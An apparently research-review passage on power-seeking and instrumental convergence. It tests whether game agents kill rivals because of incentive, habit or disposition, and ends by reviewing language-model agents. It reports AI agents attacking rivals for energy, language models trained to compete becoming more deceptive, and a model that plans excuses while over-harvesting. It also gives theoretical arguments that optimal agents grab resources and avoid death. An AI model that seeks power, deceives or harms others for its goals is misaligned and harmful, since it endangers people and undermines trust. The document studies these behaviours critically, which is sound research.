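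An agent with reason to stay alive has reason to kill a rival only if the rival uses up something the agent's goal requires, endangers the agent or holds something worth taking. Killing it must also be better than keeping away, trading or sharing. An agent that drinks from a pool that never runs dry has good reason to stay alive, but no reason to kill a harmless neighbour that drinks there too and has nothing worth taking.

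Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help achieve many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. Money helps with most human goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also value other people's welfare and the rule of law. The distinction matters less in Neural MMO, where the reward depends only on how long the agent itself survives. If killing a rival helps it survive longer, an optimal policy (one with the highest possible expected return) includes the killing.

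### Taking resources whatever the goal

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to prove part of Omohundro's argument. Their model divides the universe into regions. On each step, the agent acts in every region, and its actions can consume resources or produce new ones to use elsewhere. Its score is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

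A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that always returns the resources it uses and at some point yields more. Suppose such a plan exists in a region the agent is indifferent to, and the extra resources would let it score higher elsewhere than it otherwise could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then takes resources from that region. The same holds if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

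"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which destroys the bit and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It scores a point for each 1 in the regions it values. Suppose it values a region of three 0s and is indifferent to another region of three bits. If it leaves the second region alone, it can score at most 1, by burning one of its own 0s and using the energy to turn another into a 1. If it burns the second region, it can turn all three 0s into 1s and score 3. It would still do so if it cared about the second region, as long as changes there could affect its score by less than 2.

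This comes close to a reason to plunder that holds for any goal, since energy helps the agent whichever pattern of bits it values. But the agent meets no resistance when it burns the bits. If a defender forced it to use a unit of energy to burn each one, stripping the region would gain it nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model can handle other agents only if the agent can predict how its actions will turn out in the regions those others occupy. They also find that an agent will trade as long as trade brings in more than force.

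The result also depends on the agent having a goal that extra resources would serve. Some critics had argued that resources are so abundant that a powerful AI would leave humans alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the AI could take both the resources elsewhere and the humans' resources. That is a good reply if the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, but an agent that needs one unit of food per tick, and can already get it, gains little from taking more.

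Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the indifferent case is unsurprising, comparing it to grinding coffee beans every morning without concern for them. Thorstad adds that human designers set the value an AI places on the region where humans live, and could make it large. This is a reasonable objection to applying the theorem to AI systems in general, but survival games usually satisfy the theorem's premise by design, since a reward of 1 per tick alive gives no weight to the lives of other agents.

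### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general result. They define an agent's power in a given state as its ability to achieve a range of goals from there, and write this measure as POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the highest expected return an agent can get starting from s. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

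Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With n such states to choose from, a far-sighted agent's POWER is n/(n + 1).

Turner and colleagues prove that "most" reward functions favour an action that keeps more options open than an alternative, under two conditions. "Most" means that when any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour that action as favour the alternative. The futures available after the action must include a copy of those available after the alternative, once some pairs of states have swapped labels. The agent must also have no other way to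 reach either set of futures.

Another version of the theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. For these agents, only the states, or cycles of states, in which they can end up matter. Death is a single state with no way out, so under most reward functions the best policy avoids it if the agent could settle in any of several other states instead. In Pac-Man, the best policy under most reward functions doesn't run straight into a ghost, even though most of those functions don't resemble the game's score.

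That supports self-preservation, but killing a rival also closes off options. In an invented example, a far-sighted agent that is certain to win a fight can settle on either of two patches of food, and each final situation has a random reward. Killing the rival leaves two possible final situations, one for each patch. If the agent spares the rival, the possible final situations depend on the rival.

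| If spared, the rival | Final situations after killing | Final situations after sparing | POWER after killing | POWER after sparing | Share of reward functions for which killing now is optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is harmless, and the agent can still kill it later | 2 | 4 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| keeps the agent off one patch for good | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| kills the agent | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

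In the top row, sparing the rival is optimal for every reward function, because the agent can always kill it later. Killing it now is also optimal for the half that give their highest reward to a situation where the rival is dead. Turner and colleagues similarly argue that optimal policies for a robot in a room with a vase tend not to break the vase immediately, because that would reduce the available options. Killing a harmless rival reduces them in the same way. The theorem supports killing only if the rival would close off more options than its death does.

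Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" seeking power tends to disempower others. The action that leads to more POWER is also not always more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal. The position with the most options can be a detour for an agent whose goal lies elsewhere.

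### What counting reward functions can predict

Thorstad questions whether we can learn much about behaviour by counting reward functions. Suppose that instead of shutting down, an agent can enter "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Similarly, a survival game could let a dead agent choose one of ten colours for its "game over" screen. If the only other final states were two with the agent alive, and rewards were random, dying would be optimal for five reward functions in six.

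Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could make AI systems harmless by giving them a Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sensible agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally. Thorstad finds that reply plausible but thinks it undermines the original argument, which depended on counting states. The reply is certainly right for an agent rewarded 1 per tick alive, because every screen colour is worth nothing to it.

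Thorstad also argues that the shuffled versions of a reward function are weak evidence about a particular agent, because that agent maximises the rewards it actually has. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, presenting their result as a guide for when there is no other information about the reward and acknowledging that designers usually try to specify a good one. In a survival game the reward is known exactly, so one can check whether killing a rival increases it without counting reward functions.

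These theorems are about optimal policies. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and Turner later argued that training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues reward.

### Power with several agents

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. Tarsney thinks power probably becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves open exactly when an agent gains by disempowering others.

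In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos partly answers this question for constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. A player's POWER is the highest expected reward it could get if the others kept their current strategies, averaged over its possible goals. The players' POWERs add up to at least the constant total, and to exactly that total only in a Nash equilibrium.

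Matching pennies shows why. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins every time, and the second could do the same by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 1/2 whatever it does, so the total falls to 1. As players improve, they stop making mistakes that others could exploit. Stavrianos calls this "power-scarcity".

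A commenter objected that this was obvious, since playing better in a constant-sum game leaves less for everyone else. Turner replied that the result had been a surprise, having expected the total to stay the same however well the agents played.

The result resembles what happened in Harvest, where agents began to fight over apples only once they harvested well enough to make apples scarce. But Stavrianos's theorem assumes the conflict from the start, because in a two-player constant-sum game anything that harms one player helps the other by the same amount. Survival games are not constant-sum, since two agents can both live long or both die early.

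Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, dropped the assumption that one agent's gain is the other's loss. They put two agents in a maze of 31 cells, which gives 961 combinations of positions, and assigned each agent its own random reward for each combination. The agents' goals were therefore unrelated, although either goal could depend on where the other agent stood.

The first agent, representing a human, learned an optimal policy for each of many goals as if it were alone. Harris and Suo then fixed those policies and trained the second agent, representing a powerful AI, to respond to them. They calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of positions, then measured the correlation between the two. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

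| Discount factor | Correlation when agents can share a cell | Correlation when they can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so the agents conflicted over positions even though their goals were unrelated. With a discount factor of 0.1, for example, the first agent's POWER was 0.680 when the second agent was in a corridor next to it and 0.653 when the second was at a junction and had more choices. Part of the conflict may come from the set-up, because the first agent had no chance to adapt to the second.

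A rule against sharing a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Both short-sighted agents did worse when they stood next to each other and got in each other's way, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. A far-sighted second agent could use the rule to trap the first in a dead-end corridor. This possibility began to affect its POWER fairly abruptly at a discount factor somewhere above 0.9.

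The agents could not kill each other, so trapping is the closest thing to elimination in these experiments. To trap its rival, the second agent has to stand at the mouth of the corridor, which also limits its own movements. In a reply to a reader, Harris notes that the agent valued being able to trap its rival but, in this case, preferred to keep its own options open rather than do so. Similarly, being able to eliminate a rival may be useful for many goals even if eliminating it is useful for only a few.

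### When one option offers more power than another

Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every option that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a living agent can usually produce the same outcomes as a dead one by doing nothing.

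Most choices are less clear-cut, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 should choose the first option, which has an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 should choose the second, which has an expected value of 1/2 rather than 1/3.

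Killing a rival can involve the same kind of choice. Suppose a guard keeps an agent away from the richest patch of food, and attacking the guard is risky. An agent that needs only a little food does better on a poor patch, while an agent whose goal requires the rich patch may do better to attack. The better choice therefore depends on the agent's goal as well as on power.

Tarsney thinks power predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Seeking such power serves nearly every goal unless the agent's prospects are already very good or the attempt would require a large sacrifice. When many agents are powerful and none can dominate, the convergence thesis may predict little. In a survival game, killing the only rival might give an agent control of the whole map, but killing one of 127 rivals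 would not, especially if a replacement arrives on the next tick.

### Many goals in one game

In a particular game, killing a rival can help an agent achieve many different goals. In the earlier model of a single fight, with plentiful food, no loot and a rival that has a 1% chance of killing the agent on each step, attacking raises the agent's expected reward if its chance of winning is more than about half. That threshold is the same for any positive reward per step, whether the agent earns it by staying alive, mining or exploring.

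The result changes if the agent's goal has an end point. Suppose the agent only has to reach an exit ten steps away and has a 90% chance of getting there alive if it leaves the rival alone. Fighting first is then worthwhile only if the agent wins more than 90% of the time. If the exit is 100 steps away, the threshold falls to about 37%. If the agent earns reward only by trading with its rival, and has no other partner, killing the rival is never worthwhile.

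Bostrom's thesis also requires a means to be useful in a wide range of situations, and killing rivals does much worse on this count than staying alive. Even if the goal is always to stay alive, changing how the game supplies food, replaces the dead or ends can make killing pointless or counterproductive, while staying alive remains useful.

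## How to tell a disposition from an incentive

Researchers can put a trained agent into a game where killing no longer benefits it and measure how much it still fights. The result is harder to interpret, because the agent could keep fighting out of either habit or a taste for harm.

### Harm as a means and harm as an end

Psychologists have long classified human aggression by its purpose. In hostile aggression the main aim is to hurt the victim, while in instrumental aggression harm is a means to something else. *Some dychotomous classifications of aggression according to its function* (Ramirez, 2009) traces the distinction through many authors, including Seymour Feshbach in 1964 and Berkowitz in 1993. One of its examples of instrumental aggression is a hit man who kills for money. Another comes from surveys in which Wann and colleagues asked basketball players about injuring opponents.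 About 34% would at least consider breaking a player's leg as an instrumental act, compared with 14% as a hostile one.

The older definitions also described hostile aggression as angry and unplanned, and instrumental aggression as cool and premeditated. Bushman and Anderson argued in 2001 that this division was no longer useful for human aggression, though they thought it still captured important features of aggression in animals. They objected that it confuses an act's purpose with whether the act is automatic or controlled, and that it ignores acts with several motives. Someone who robs an old enemy, for example, may want both money and revenge. In *Human Aggression* (2002), Anderson and Bushman instead treat intent to harm as the immediate goal of all aggression and distinguish acts by their ultimate goal, typically profit in a robbery and harm in an assault.

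Ramirez still favours two broad types of aggression because questionnaire scores for the hostile, reactive and impulsive kinds correlate highly with one another, as do scores for the instrumental, proactive and premeditated kinds. These correlations come from people, and trained agents may not show the same pattern.

Confusing purpose with automaticity matters even more for trained agents. An agent that attacks out of habit acts without planning, as a hostile aggressor does, but it learned the habit because attacking brought it food or safety. So we need to ask separately whether the agent works out the consequences of an attack and whether it values harming the rival for its own sake.

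Spite is a sharper concept for harm as an end. For an agent that earns reward, it means paying a cost to lower someone else's payoff. A simple way to model it is to suppose that an agent maximises

its own return − s × its rival's return

where s is the weight it gives to the rival's losses. Rewarding an agent for its relatives' payoffs is the same formula with the sign reversed. If an attack costs the attacker K overall and the rival D, it is worthwhile when s × D is greater than K. For example, an agent that gives up a return of 5 to take 50 from its rival must have an s of at least 0.1. K has to take account of everything the attacker gains later from reduced competition.

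### Habits and devalued outcomes

Animal psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions from habits by changing the value of an action's outcome, a method Adams and Dickinson developed around 1980. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of how brains and machines predict the future, explains that a goal-directed rat should then stop pressing, because it presses to get the food. A habitual rat should keep pressing, because the experimenter has devalued the food but not the pressing.

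Rats generally stop pressing the lever after moderate training but carry on after a great deal of it. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* applies the same procedure to a simulated agent, which earns 1 for pressing the lever and collecting the food until the experimenter pairs the food with poison, worth −1.

During the test, the lever delivers no food. Otherwise the rat could learn by pressing that it no longer wanted the food, and the experiment would measure that new learning. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse took two tests. Before one, it had 45 minutes to drink the flavour it had been earning, and before the other it drank a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. A general loss of appetite can't explain this, since they also drank before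 the other test.

Continued pressing doesn't prove that an action is a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions can look like habits if the experimenter doesn't devalue the outcome enough. For example, a rat that is only half full may keep pressing because it still wants the food.

This research is the background to Leibo and colleagues' reading of their Gathering agents as models of habit. That comparison is less secure than it was in 2017. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts question whether habits are the same as the kind of learning those agents used, and link habits to repetition instead.

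Copying the rat experiment exactly would tell us nothing about a Gathering agent, because reward affects the agent's network only through training. If researchers set the value of an apple to zero and stop training, the network's outputs stay the same, so the agent keeps shooting and collecting apples. An informative test must change something the agent can observe, and the agent must already have had a chance to learn what that change means.

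### Five tests on a frozen policy

A policy is frozen when training stops and its network no longer changes. Freezing it serves the same purpose as withholding food from the rat, since the agent can't learn the new rules by trial and error. An agent with memory could still adapt during play, so its first few encounters are the most informative.

The tests are useful only if they change the game so that the explanations predict different behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, illustrate this with learned helplessness. Dogs that received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. They could have learned that nothing they did mattered, as researchers thought for decades, or passivity could be the default response, which animals learn to suppress when they have control. Both accounts predicted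 the same behaviour in every shock experiment. Amat and colleagues distinguished between them by silencing a brain region while rats were ending their own shocks. The rats still learned to end the shocks, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which only the second account predicted.

The simplest test for a survival-game agent is to remove the benefit of killing. Researchers can do this by making food plentiful, taking away the loot and using a rival that never attacks. An agent that planned its attacks and valued only its own return would then stop attacking. Researchers have already run a similar test of cooperation on language models, using the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that some models cooperated through the final round, while Gemini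 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Gemini's switch looks strategic, but cooperating to the end could reflect either a disposition to cooperate or a habit.

Researchers can measure how strong the tendency is by taking some food from the agent whenever it attacks and letting it see the size of this penalty. A planner with no spite stops attacking once the penalty exceeds its own gain, while a spiteful planner continues until the penalty exceeds that gain plus s × D, so it will give up more food for an attack that does more harm. Researchers could therefore keep the attacker's gain the same and vary how much the victim loses. This tests spite better than a single high penalty, because an agent attacking out of habit might continue whatever the penalty.

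Researchers can also give the agent a way to get the same benefit without harming its rival. For example, a switch might fence off a patch of food for the agent for as long as a kill would have kept the rival away, while the rival gets an equal patch elsewhere. If the switch is as quick and safe as an attack, a planner that maximizes only its own return has no reason to prefer attacking. An agent that gives up reward to attack is either acting out of habit or gaining something from the harm.

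Disabling the usual weapon helps to distinguish a habit of attacking from an aim to harm. A habit is a set of particular responses to particular situations, so the agent may keep firing a disabled weapon but has no reason to look for a substitute. An agent that aims to harm its rival should try something else, such as trapping it. Researchers must also remove the benefit of killing, since otherwise an agent that plans to gain that benefit would look for another method too.

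Finally, researchers can resume training under rules that penalize attacks and time how quickly the attacks fade. This is the weakest of the tests, because the time depends on things unrelated to hostility. Suppose an agent faces the same choice repeatedly, and each attack now lowers its reward by c while holding back leaves it unchanged. If the agent attacks with probability p, policy-gradient training lowers its log-odds of attacking at an average rate proportional to c × p × (1 − p), so attacks don't fade at all when c is zero. When p is close to 1, the agent rarely tries the alternative, so it learns slowly. An agent that attacks 99% of the time takes about eight times as long to fall to 50% as one that starts at 90%.

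A fair comparison would therefore measure how long the agents take to drop a harmless habit, such as walking to a spot where food used to grow, that starts out as likely as shooting and loses them as much reward. Gathering's agents also learn from a store of past steps, so unless researchers empty it before retraining, the agents will keep relearning from old shots that earned reward.

| Test | Planner that values only its own return | Habit | Aggressive disposition |
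| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visibly remove the benefit of killing | Stops attacking | Keeps attacking where the scene resembles training | Keeps attacking |
| Charge for each attack | Stops when the price exceeds its gain | Ignores the price until retrained | Pays more than its gain, and more still for greater harm |
| Offer the same gain without harm | Takes the cheaper or safer option | Keeps attacking if the usual trigger is present | Prefers to attack, even at some extra cost |
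| Remove the benefit and disable the weapon | Leaves the rival alone | Fires the dead weapon or does nothing in particular | Looks for another way to harm the rival |
| Retrain with costly attacks | Has stopped before retraining starts | Fades as fast as a matched harmless habit | May fade more slowly, or return in new settings |

The predictions assume an agent that notices and understands the change and is flexible enough to find a new means if it has a reason to. In a network too small for that, a habit of attacking that outlasts its benefits would already meet the loose definition of an aggressive disposition, and further tests might not reveal any difference.

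Schulz and Scheuber suggest two safeguards for every row. The first is to compare the agent over repeated runs with an identical copy that did not receive the training in question. The second is to distinguish an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. An agent that stops attacking after retraining may have lost the ability to aim, which researchers can check by making attacks increase its reward again.

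### A policy trained in scarcity and tested in plenty

In the earlier example based on Gathering, an attack that took 5 frames removed the rival for 25 and gained the attacker 5 apples, so training would favour it. Suppose researchers freeze a policy trained there and move it to a map where apples grow back faster than two players can pick them. Each player collects 0.5 apples per frame whether or not the other is present, so an attacker misses 2.5 apples and gains nothing. If the agent still attacks whenever its rival returns, it spends 5 of every 30 frames attacking and loses a sixth of its harvest.

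The agent's behavior on the new map is ambiguous either way. If the attacks stop, the agent may have worked out that they no longer help, or it may have a habit of firing at a rival when few apples are nearby, a situation that rarely arises on a plentiful map. If the attacks continue, the cause could be a habit or a disposition, or the agent may be acting arbitrarily because it has never seen a map so full of apples.

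A coloured border around the map could help tell a disposition from an incentive. In training, the agent forages alone on green-bordered maps, where apples grow back quickly, and on red-bordered maps, where they grow back slowly. It meets rivals only on red maps. Researchers then freeze the policy and place the agent on a green map with a rival, with no more apples in view at the start than on a red map. The agent has learned that apples grow back quickly on green maps and how rivals affect the food supply, but it has never had to use both facts at once. For comparison, the researchers train a second agent from the same starting network, with rivals on both kinds of map.

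The researchers have to turn off random exploration before counting shots, because at Gathering's final training setting it alone would produce about 1.25 shots per 100 frames. Suppose the policy then fires 12 shots per 100 frames on red maps and 9 on green ones, while the copy fires 1 on green maps. The border has reduced the policy's firing by only a quarter, so planning explains little of it. Subtracting the copy's 1 shot from the policy's 9 on green maps leaves about 8 shots per 100 frames for habit or disposition to explain.

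The researchers next disable the beam on the green map and watch whether the agent harms the rival in another way, one that never benefited it in training. A switch that locks the rival out of its patch would be suitable, as long as the agent learned how the switch works on maps where it was alone. Racing the rival to its apples would not, because that benefits the agent when apples are scarce and may also be a habit. If the agent lines up with the rival and fires the disabled beam, habit is the better explanation. If it gives up apples to reach the switch and lock the rival out, and does so much more often than the copy, habit is hard to defend as the explanation.

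### What researchers have tried on game-playing agents

Leibo and colleagues may already have produced some of the data needed for this case. They estimated Gathering's payoffs separately for each setting of the game, so the scarcity-trained "defectors" appear to have played on plentiful maps too. But they published only the payoffs from those games, not how often the defectors fired. The published firing rates come from agents trained separately in each setting, so they show what agents learned there.

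Another example that doesn't quite separate a disposition from an incentive comes from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. In one game, players claim resources by painting them and can zap each other. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes a player that received no extra reward for zapping but trained alongside others that did. It became very aggressive, and the designers then used it as an opponent for the agents they were testing. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes opponents trained in the same way as still "interested primarily in claiming territory". Their aggression carried over to new partners, but the game still rewarded taking territory, so that incentive could explain it.

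No published study of survival-game agents appears to have run any of the five tests in full on a frozen policy. Researchers have removed the benefit of killing and introduced penalties, but they have generally trained new agents under the new rules. They do not seem to have penalized a frozen agent for attacks it learned when attacking carried no penalty, or offered it a harmless way to get the same gain. They also do not seem to have disabled its weapon when killing brought no benefit, to see whether it found other ways to harm rivals, or retrained attackers and compared how fast the attacks and a harmless habit faded. Claims that such agents are or aren't aggressive by disposition therefore lack the most relevant evidence.

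### Goals that outlast their usefulness

There is better evidence on whether agents trained for other tasks carry old goals into new settings. In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that was only correlated with reward in training. For example, in a maze from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a policy might reliably go to its target's old location and ignore the new one.

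That work also measured whether a policy was pursuing a goal. It compared two descriptions of the policy's behaviour, one as an "agent" heading for some square in the maze and the other as a "device" that responds mechanically to its inputs. Policies counted as agents whether they headed for the right square or the wrong one, but a policy that had failed to learn to navigate did not. A similar measure could be useful for fighting if the possible goals included "the rival is dead". A policy with a fixed response to a nearby rival should look more like a device.

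The Monster Gridworld in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) comes closer to the scarcity case. An agent collects apples and can pick up shields, each of which destroys a monster on contact. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters are around and on apples once they are gone. One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, they collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. They did shift somewhat towards apples during the longer episodes, so their behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present. An agent trained to kill when resources are scarce might similarly kill less when they are plentiful, but still too often.

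Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a condition under which such a stand-in goal can survive training. Suppose each game's return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the stand-in and the true goal call for different behaviour in a fraction α of the training games. A policy that always follows the stand-in loses at most 1 in those games and nothing in the rest, so its average shortfall is at most α. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, the stand-in can survive whenever α is no greater than ε. A killing policy usually loses much less than 1 in the games where the goals differ. If killing when resources are plentiful lowers the return by 0.1, and resources are plentiful in a tenth of the training games, the average shortfall is only 0.01.

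The theorem shows that a stand-in goal can survive, but not how likely this is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also propose a remedy in which an adversary chooses the training games where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In a survival game, the adversary would keep presenting plentiful maps until needless killing stopped. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization, and find that existing versions reduce it but don't always eliminate it.

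In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, then retrained copies of them to reach a different object, with 3 million steps in each stage. The 108 agents then faced mazes containing two objects, in 276 combinations. About 90% of the time, a simple score for each object predicted which of the two the agents would choose more often, so their preferences were fairly coherent even among objects they had never encountered. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that played no part in the second goal.

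If fighting behaves in the same way, an agent could stop attacking during retraining and then attack in a different kind of game. Researchers would need to time how quickly its attacks faded and then test it in new settings. Brown and Young's agents held on to a preference for crosses or rings, so persistence isn't unique to aggression.

### Whether narrow training spreads in language models

Neural MMO's small networks can only move and attack, so a habit of fighting can affect little else they do. Language models can do far more, and narrow training sometimes changes their behavior broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident when they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further) to write insecure code. The models then misbehaved on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

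Researchers still dispute the explanation. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley and colleagues referred only vaguely to a "malicious persona" learned from the code, and later researchers found shifts inside the models that resemble a change of character. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment spreads broadly but unevenly. A model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how it would behave on that question afterward. Some of what looks like a newly trained disposition may therefore depend on tendencies the model already had.

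To isolate the effect of training, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures the change in eight kinds of misconduct between a model and its fine-tuned version, and pairs each harmful training set with a matched benign one. Researchers could adapt this design to survival games by training one copy of a language model on a game that rewards killing and another on the same game with killing disabled, then comparing how the two copies behave outside the game.

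Training models to compete can also increase misconduct, though so far this has been measured only while the models were competing. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win customers, voters or social media audiences in simulations. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even when the models were explicitly instructed to be truthful. Deceiving an audience may help to win it over, so an incentive is enough to explain these results. Evidence of a disposition would require the trained models to deceive people when there was nothing to win.

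A model may also carry over skill without hostility. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether gains from training with win-or-lose rewards transfer to games not seen in training. A model could get better at misleading opponents in many games without becoming more inclined to mislead anyone outside them.

In the simulated market of *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language model traders had about 1.6 times the usual odds of sending a misaligned message, such as a misleading claim, when their stock was low. The experiment could not show whether they misled others to obtain goods or skipped checking their claims under pressure.

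*Social Priors* (2026) comes closest to showing a learned antisocial tendency in a resource game. After antisocial training, groups of language models exhausted a shared resource in 1.1 months on average, and none of the 15 groups reached month 12. One antisocial model among four ordinary ones was enough to make an otherwise stable group collapse. In one such run, the antisocial model took 30 tons in the first month while the others took 10 each, and it planned its excuses before making the catch.

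The antisocial training changed these models' behavior under unchanged rules, so the rules alone can't explain the difference. But taking 30 tons instead of 10 also benefits the taker immediately, so greed, a short horizon, or a wish to harm the others could explain the results equally well. Letting the model choose between a large catch for itself and a smaller one that also spoils the others' catch would distinguish greed from spite.

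## Language-model agents under the same rules

The agents in Gathering and the 2019 version of Neural MMO began as random networks and learned to fight only from playing the game. A language model has already been trained to predict a vast amount of human writing, including war reports, survival stories and strategy guides, and its developer has then trained it further to follow instructions and avoid certain kinds of harm. Researchers who put language models into survival games usually don't train them any further, so rewards from the game don't change the network. The model receives the rules only through its prompt, the text it is given before each decision.

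An attack by such an agent therefore can't be a habit that the game reinforced. The model may have reasoned that killing would help it, and it can often write out that reasoning. It may be role-playing, continuing a survival story the way such stories usually go. Or its earlier training may have left it with a tendency to harm or spare others, whatever the benefit.

If two models behave differently under identical rules, the rules alone can't explain the difference. The models may have different dispositions, but the wording of the prompt, the behaviour of the other agents and chance can also change what a model does.

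### Two starving agents

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct*, Masumori and Ikegami put language-model agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape. The model decides when to attack, rather than following a fixed rule. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put or sending a message uses 1, and a piece of food gives 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The prompt sets no goal, but it lists "attack and kill" as a way to get other agents' energy, and the model has to describe its "thoughts and feelings" on every step.

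In the harshest test, two agents start next to each other with 20 units each on a grid without food. According to the prompt, an attack uses no energy and can't fail. An agent that stays put lasts about 20 steps, while one that immediately kills its neighbour and takes its 20 units lasts about 40, so an agent that cared only about living longer would attack at once.

Masumori and Ikegami repeated the test with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the prompt. In another experiment, they ordered a single agent to fetch treasure from the far side of a poisoned area and warned it that stepping on the poison would soon kill it. The table gives the results as counts out of six trials.

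| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

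The figure of six trials is an inference, because Masumori and Ikegami report only percentages, such as 83.3% for GPT-4o, all multiples of one sixth. Their averages for energy sharing also fit six trials. GPT-4.1 mini, when told it was a game, shared in 16.7% of trials, with a mean of 2.83 shares per trial and a standard deviation of 6.94. If all the shares happened in one trial out of n, the standard deviation divided by the mean is √n, and 6.94/2.83 is about 2.45, the square root of 6.

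With so few trials, some of the differences could be due to chance. If the added sentence had no effect on GPT-4o, a split at least as uneven as five attacks to one would still occur about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop from three attacks to none is even weaker evidence of an effect. A model that attacks in 40% of trials would make no attacks in six trials about 5% of the time, so a zero in the table doesn't prove that a model never attacks. But the five models with zeros made no attacks in 30 trials combined, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference between them and GPT-4o.

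### Instinct, role-play or arithmetic

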